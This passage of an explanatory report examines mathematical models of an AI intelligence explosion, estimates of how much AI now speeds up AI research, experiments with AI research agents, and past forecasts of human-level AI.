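If computing power stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, and the equation reduces to the original one with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

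In this model, the return to research effort is λ/β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so it indicates whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1, the return and r are both 1.5, and all the doublings finish in 41 months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the return is still 1.5, but r is only 1.2 and the doublings take almost eight years.

Readers can easily confuse the two quantities because Chan and colleagues use the letter r for the return, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent. The difference hardly matters in Chan and colleagues' calculation, which uses averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, making both quantities about 1.39.

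Their value for λ, 1.40, is surprising because crowding should keep λ at or below 1. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way. If λ is really 1 and the return is still 1.39, β must be about 0.72, and progress accelerates more gently, with r = 1.28. If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, r falls just below 1 and progress doesn't accelerate. Growth rates alone aren't enough to determine which is right, because only the ratio of λ to β can be calculated from steady growth in effort and efficiency.

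The outcome also depends on how a company uses its AI labour. Using the same averages, Li and colleagues consider a company that diverts some of it to other work, such as safety research. If the company always diverts half, progress takes about 2.6 times as long but still accelerates. To hold progress to exponential growth, the company would have to keep increasing the share, to 47 percent once AI was ten times as efficient as at the start and 85 percent once it was a thousand times as efficient.

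### Faster than exponential but never infinite

All of this assumes that the speed of improvement is proportional to some power of A. On that assumption, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord points out that economists chose this form for convenience and shows that the conclusion depends on it.

His counterexample is dA/dt = k·A·ln A, where ln A is the natural logarithm of A. The logarithm rises without limit, so the growth rate does too. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but they shorten too slowly for their total time to have a limit. The table compares this formula with r = 1.5. In both cases, A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

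| Doubling | Months with r = 1.5 | Months with A·ln A |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| All doublings together | 41 | No limit |

When growth follows A·ln A, efficiency is squared every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After ten years it has doubled 1,023 times, but it remains finite at every date. This is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil described. Ord found that Kurzweil had defended this formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

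The formula could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord concedes that this is a special case, and that a little crowding or a small increase in difficulty would change the result. To test any other formula, he adds up the time each small increase in A takes as A grows without limit, and there is a singularity only if the total time is finite.

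This makes a singularity very hard to recognise in advance. In the table, the formula that never reaches infinity is ahead for the first eight doublings, by which point efficiency has risen 256-fold. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

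Even someone who knew the right formula might recognise the acceleration late. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows how much each would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. By their formula, if each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs roughly eight or nine improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent chance of error. By then only about a tenth of the expected time before infinity is left. If each improvement adds 1 percent, the observer needs about 130, but about 60 percent of the time is left. Real observers know much less, so they would probably need longer.

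### Why generation time matters

The equations so far assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, each round takes one generation time, because a successor can't do any work until it is finished. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its speaker. The feedback gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. People hear this as a smooth rise, but in AI the steps can last for months.

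If the generation time never changes, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year. By the end of the second year it is above 10⁵², but it is still finite because only eight generations have passed and each added a finite amount. If the same rule worked continuously, without waiting for each generation to finish, A would reach infinity after three months.

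Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time only if the improvements add up without limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.

An endless series of generations fits into a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total approaches 24 months, like the doublings for r = 2. If the generations instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with the hundredth taking 12 ÷ 100 months, the times still shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. The first 100 generations take about five years and the first 1,000 about seven and a half.

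Bigger improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, so A soon becomes too long to write down. But there is no singularity, because the generation times shrink only in proportion to 1/n, as in the slower example above. If they shrank fast enough, there would be a singularity even if each generation added only the same small amount to A.

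A falling doubling time can therefore be misleading. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first doubles A once, the second doubles it twice and the third doubles it four times. If this pattern continues, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 to 0.75 and approaches zero, but A never reaches infinity. For this reason, Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

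In a calculation by Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, so the formula reaches infinity about two months after the tenfold mark. Training runs can take three months or more, so unless developers shorten them or find a way around them, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into less time than one run takes. It must therefore stop being accurate before it reaches infinity, and possibly before the pace has risen tenfold.

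### The steps that resist shortening

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both of Ord's conditions. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. But building a chip factory takes more than faster thinking. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method manufacturers use to print the finest patterns on chips, takes decades.

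Rounds of improvement are shorter for software, but training is a serious obstacle. Each adjustment in a training run starts from the result of the previous one, so developers can use more chips to run more experiments at once, but not to make these adjustments all at the same time. They can shorten the run with faster chips or with methods that need fewer adjustments.

Some changes to an AI system take only seconds, such as rewriting the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. A model could rewrite that software thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly because the model itself would stay the same.

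Suppose the first training run takes 100 days and each new generation cuts the time by 30 percent. The first three runs take 100, 70 and 49 days, and infinitely many runs would fit into about 333 days. Now suppose every generation also needs five days of testing that nobody can shorten. The total time now grows without limit, so there is no singularity, and the same would be true if the testing took five minutes. But with five days of testing, developers could still eventually produce about 70 generations a year.

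Having to retrain AI models from scratch would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. Davidson (2025) simulated the delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which he called a rough research note. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in total unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. His theoretical analysis predicted smaller delays because it assumed that training runs would already have become very short.

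Ord expects something similar to happen in stages. At first, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and progress is faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, the software approaches the limit of what it can do and progress levels off, giving the whole curve an S shape.

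If each generation makes AI 50 percent more efficient and the generation time falls from 12 months to one month, efficiency would grow by 50 percent a year at first and about 130-fold a year later. There would be no singularity, but two years of progress at the old pace would take two months, which is fast enough for an intelligence explosion. In practice, the length of the shortest possible generation, whether a month or an hour, matters much more than whether efficiency could ever become infinite, and mathematics alone can't determine that length.

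The closest thing to a published reply supports Ord. Li and colleagues assume a fixed delay before an improvement begins to help with research, and prove that any such delay, however short, prevents a singularity in their model, though growth is still double exponential. With a three-month delay and a return of 1.386, efficiency would eventually be squared about every 6.4 months. Their proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately. Chan and colleagues, writing a month after Ord, cite his paper as a theoretical discussion of generation time and don't dispute it.

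### Using millions of researchers at once

Another weakness of Jones's model, when applied to AI, is that it allows progress to become arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they know what to try next.

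He proposes that the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. If a company has ten million AI researchers but can coordinate only one million, the other nine million add nothing. Better software for managing teams of AI agents raises the limit, but inventing it also takes research and time.

An explosion then depends on how fast this coordinating technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, Jones's model is correct. If it improves more slowly than their number grows, but faster than AI technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, though a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, full automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. A return above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion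 in Trammell's model.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI systems can share code and experimental records immediately, and a new copy doesn't need years of education, so switching from people to AI could raise the limit enormously in one jump. He agrees that the copies' shared blind spots are a severe limitation today, and suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. But he expects developers to make the copies more varied eventually.

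Researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit rises, but they could measure it. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and the same amount of time. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination software changes it.

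### What the formulas leave out

These models describe efficiency better than intelligence. If A doubles because AI systems cost half as much to run, a company can run twice as many of them, as the formula assumes. If A doubles because training becomes more efficient, the company can train a more capable system instead. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in capability is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. They point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case the formula would underestimate the benefit of greater intelligence.

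Ord says that a model of this kind describes an "efficiency explosion", and that nobody using it has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He treats the efficiency model as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more than improving efficiency. Whether it is a lower bound depends on how accurate the rest of the model is, including its assumptions about crowding and computing power.

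Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose A is the average number of tasks an AI system does per mistake. If it makes a mistake on one task in 100, A is 100. If it stops making mistakes on those tasks, A is infinite, although the system may be no better at anything else. A report that some measure of AI is heading for infinity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it measures.

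The people who use these formulas don't expect efficiency to become infinite. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that AI software could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times more efficient after AI takes over the research. That is 20 to 53 doublings, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The range is wide because little is known about where the limit is. Ord adds that progress could stop earlier if AI ran out of suitable training data or if neural networks turned out to have limits that a different design would avoid.

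An exponential curve can describe a population's growth until food runs short, so a formula can be useful even if it eventually fails. But researchers have tested Jones's model only on growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Applying it to an intelligence explosion means assuming λ and β would stay the same when growth was many times faster and AI did all the research. Ord's generation time is easier to check, because a company can record when each model begins to help build the next.

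## How much AI now speeds up AI research

In the equations of self-improvement, the outcome depends on a few numbers, which researchers have begun to estimate. The most complete attempt so far is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It concludes that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

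Faster AI progress wouldn't by itself show self-sustaining acceleration, because progress can also speed up when companies hire more people and buy more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch AI dates a faster trend in its index of AI capabilities to early 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, about a year later, so agents of this kind can't have started the trend.

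Cunningham and his co-authors use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, so no real event could meet their definition. It is more useful to test for self-sustaining acceleration, because without it, software alone can't produce an explosion even in the looser sense that Chan and colleagues use.

### Following an improvement around the loop

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. If 1 percent more fertiliser raises a harvest by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities, and AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

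return to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

If researchers make AI software 1 percent more efficient, their company can train a more capable model on the same chips. The better model adds to the research effort, which makes the software more efficient again. If the product of the proportional effects at each step is above 1, the second efficiency gain is larger than the first.

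Two of the three elasticities have usable estimates. AI software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return to research effort about 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 37 tests into a single number. On the paper's figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

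The paper has almost no direct evidence of how much research effort increases with AI capability, so it calculates how large the increase would have to be for each doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. If each extra point on the index made AI research 15 percent more productive, 4.5 points would nearly double the research effort. With a return of 1, that is about enough to reach the threshold. A gain above 15 percent would make each doubling faster than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from the older model to the newer one raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

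One estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of AI raises the research effort by less than 50 percent, and progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. An average of 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

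### How far the answer depends on the inputs

The fourfold figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff rated their own productivity. The survey also appears in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point.

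Faster engineers also don't speed up every part of AI research, because it depends on large amounts of computing as well as staff. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff supply a third of the research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6.

These corrections lower the estimate, but an average over 16 points could also obscure a recent jump. In a hypothetical case where productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those four would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The authors do think the response has been rising.

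The threshold is also uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. The table shows how the threshold changes across published estimates of that rate, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research effort | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
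| 3 times | Initial training (the authors' choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below 9 percent, and self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun if the engineers' fourfold figure were right. If productivity had only doubled, it wouldn't have begun in any row of the table.

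Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If more effort is producing the same progress, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation therefore moderately supports the view that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself, but it gives very little guidance on how soon that might change.

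### Gains that stay narrow or run out

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress only in narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think these are more likely to accelerate first, because a computer can check whether a change makes a program faster much more easily than it can check a business plan. AI might then improve very quickly at programming and mathematics while most of the economy changes slowly.

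Even narrow progress might come in short spurts. One example is the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, no human or AI researcher can make it more than twice as efficient.

Cunningham and others at METR looked for this pattern in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. They estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1 percent of speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they don't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that a company could keep speeding up research just by running its agents for longer.

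### Estimates of the return to research effort

The return of 1 in the calculation above is one growth rate divided by another. Researchers have also estimated the return in several kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho covered five fields in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Ho and Parker Whitfill later studied three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report the ranges.

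| Field | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | |
| Computer vision | | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan) | | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 |

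Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, so they are consistent with either acceleration or fading progress. The estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1. Erdil and his co-authors also found that dividing growth rates probably overestimates the return for chess substantially. If the same is true of AI research, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent is too low.

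Another problem with the historical data is that computing power grew rapidly during the same years. Some ideas help mainly in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. A study that attributes those gains to research alone will overestimate how much progress researchers could make with a fixed number of chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have found better methods for small models.

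Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which suggests that the true return is higher.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published another assessment in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both that report and the 2024 study indicate that software progress doesn't accelerate without additional feedback, such as AI joining the research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that the evidence on returns is inconclusive but recommends preparing for rapid growth anyway. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that rapid growth is likely.

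### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

These returns matter less if AI researchers spend their time waiting for computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigated whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Careful thought might let researchers design better experiments and run fewer of them, but they might still need a lot of computing power to test every promising idea.

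Whitfill and Wu used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, that suggests computing and employees can replace each other.

In the simpler of two models, each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. This implies that labour and computing are good substitutes, so a vast AI workforce could keep making progress on a fixed number of chips.

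The other model counts experiments close to the size of the largest AI systems. Calculations became cheaper, but the largest systems grew so much that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for them, which suggests that employees could not replace the experiments. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a company that doubled its researchers without running more near-full-sized experiments would gain nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed human team could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

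The data are too weak to choose between the models. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing in 2024 as it did on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

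Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used 10 percent of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as training, while the earlier figure was a third as much. The two figures may divide the work differently, but a 27-fold gap shows how little outsiders know about an important input to AI research.

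Researchers may be able to avoid full-sized experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size could predict the result of a full-sized one, a company could run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-sized test. This would be a one-time gain, though, and as models grew, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests.

A company could study the question directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents instead of extra staff to reduce the cost. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the much cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

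### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work.

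The share of work at level 4 or above rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including workplace messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists.

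A rise this large is unlikely to come entirely from lenient ratings, but it measures who does the work and is weak evidence of how fast the research advances. Some of the work that Claude leads may be extra experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. These would raise Claude's share of the work without freeing anyone's time, and they might or might not be useful.

Anthropic has also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But programmers can add a lot of code without achieving much, and Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at only half that.

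People disagree even more about how a gain in staff productivity affects the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require a gain about ten times as large as the fourfold one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* disputes this. Its author guesses that the pace would double if AI made researchers' work about five times as fast, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eight times. If the author's guess is right, a true fourfold speedup would bring AI progress close to twice its normal pace, while Anthropic's estimate implies a much smaller effect. The author also doubts the fourfold figure, and thinks that better measurements would be difficult but feasible.

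OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Fortune (2026) called the post's account of automation unusually detailed, and noted OpenAI's admission that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Well-defined tasks are only part of research, and Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model when they wrote, failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

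In July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The smaller model's 81-page technical documentation doesn't mention this. By contrast, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made a modest but definite improvement by cutting a language model's training time by 1 percent. Overall, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

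### When nobody supplies a score

Most tests of AI research, including Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, give the agents a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a target. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers. Because the original findings were not yet public, the agents could not have learned them in training or found them online.

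One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and additional computing power for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found the writing very hard to follow. In the paper on tables, the agents tried a few ways of detecting a change and failed. They concluded that no method based on the model's internal workings could succeed, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap".

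The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments that most of the team had expected to stop them. Both reviewers found the initial hypotheses similar to their own first ideas, and each saw a minor result of interest. The agents' judgment was much worse. In the persona project, they planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

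Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents mostly added caveats to their claims and did not reconsider the research. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good work, companies could use their verdicts to train better research agents. This experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

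Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The result may not hold for long, and they plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The experiment explains how AI can lead a quarter of a company's research work without yet greatly speeding it up. People at the company still choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on those decisions and how much comes from improving a clear score. If most of the progress comes from improving clear scores, their agents' poor judgment matters much less.

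### What outsiders can check

| Evidence | What people outside the companies can check |
|---|---|
| Scores on public tests | They can test any model that a company has released |
| Kirgis and colleagues' experiment | They can read the reviews and the public project's logs, and repeat the method |
| Returns to research effort | They can recalculate them, but only with rough stand-ins for effort and computing |
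| Productivity gains at AI companies | They can compare the claims with wider surveys, but cannot observe the work |
| Anthropic's index | They cannot check the ratings without its internal records |
| How companies divide research spending | They have only partial estimates, and none for running AI researchers |

Public tests can also lag, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key measurements, which would make its index much more credible.

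Companies do not disclose what share of their research spending goes on running AI systems as researchers, though this figure would be especially useful. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company divides its budget efficiently, the share indicates how strongly research responds to better AI. They use studies from 2023 to estimate that one more index point is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share gives the gain in total research effort. Even at the higher estimate, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold.

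The same method can be used to check the 9 percent figure, which would be correct only if the share were already between about 30 and 60 percent. The authors think the share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which is another reason to suspect that 9 percent is too high. OpenAI's hundredfold increase doesn't show how large the share is now. It must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could now be anywhere from a fraction of 1 percent to most of the company's research computing.

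## When it might happen and how earlier forecasts turned out

Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are too uncertain to predict when an intelligence explosion might happen, but people have published dates since 1965. The first date predicted for a superhuman machine passed without one being built. Computers powerful enough to match a brain arrived roughly when Moravec expected, but human-level AI did not. In the last two years, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI.

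### The old dates

| Forecast | Kind | Due | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | Ability | 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec: enough computing power for a human-level machine | Hardware | 2010 | Right, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Moravec: human-level AI | Ability | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Vinge: the singularity | Ability | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | Ability | 2029 | Not yet due |
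| Kurzweil: the singularity | Both | 2045 | Not yet due, but hardware is behind his schedule |

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was at least 26 years too early, but since he claimed only that it was more likely than not, one miss is only mild evidence against him as a forecaster.

IBM's supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 2008. That is a hundred times Moravec's 1980s estimate for the brain, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably enough to match the brain. But computers in 2010 could not hold a sensible conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph. A forecast that human-level AI would arrive with this hardware would have been wrong by well over a decade.

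According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030. He had said that if hardware levelled off in the early 2000s, it would be a sign that the singularity wasn't coming. Hardware did not level off, but that alone doesn't make a singularity by 2030 likely.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is unusually easy to check because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, under written rules that include two-hour interviews. His date for the singularity depends more on hardware. In 2023, computing power per dollar was about a hundredth of what he had forecast. At one doubling every 16 months, reaching the forecast level would take almost nine years, which would delay his singularity date to the mid-2050s or later.

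Von Foerster used a hyperbolic model to predict that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, as Alexander notes in *1960* (2019). That day has passed with a little over eight billion people alive, so the forecast was wrong even though the model fit past data very closely.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which their combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

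| Survey | Year of 50 percent chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But earlier forecasts had also given dates near 2042. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which a different mix of experts put the 50 percent date between about 2040 and 2050, with superintelligence less than 30 years later.

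The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50 percent date for automating all of them was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. But a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so the date for jobs shouldn't be later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. The researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents with a settled view of the future would not give such different dates, so neither date deserves much trust.

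Survey forecasts also depend on analysts' choices. Respondents match years with probabilities. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, which involves several judgement calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The sample is another weakness. About 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to work in it, so other surveys may be biased towards optimism. The latest answers also predate Claude Code and most of the evidence that AI can do AI research.

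### What they said about an intelligence explosion

In its 2016 survey, published in 2017, AI Impacts also asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
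|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance. When AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the question, the median answer was "about even". The median respondent in 2022 gave a higher chance, 80 percent, to a slower version, in which machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress within 30 years of matching people at every task. Researchers therefore disagreed mainly about how suddenly the change would come.

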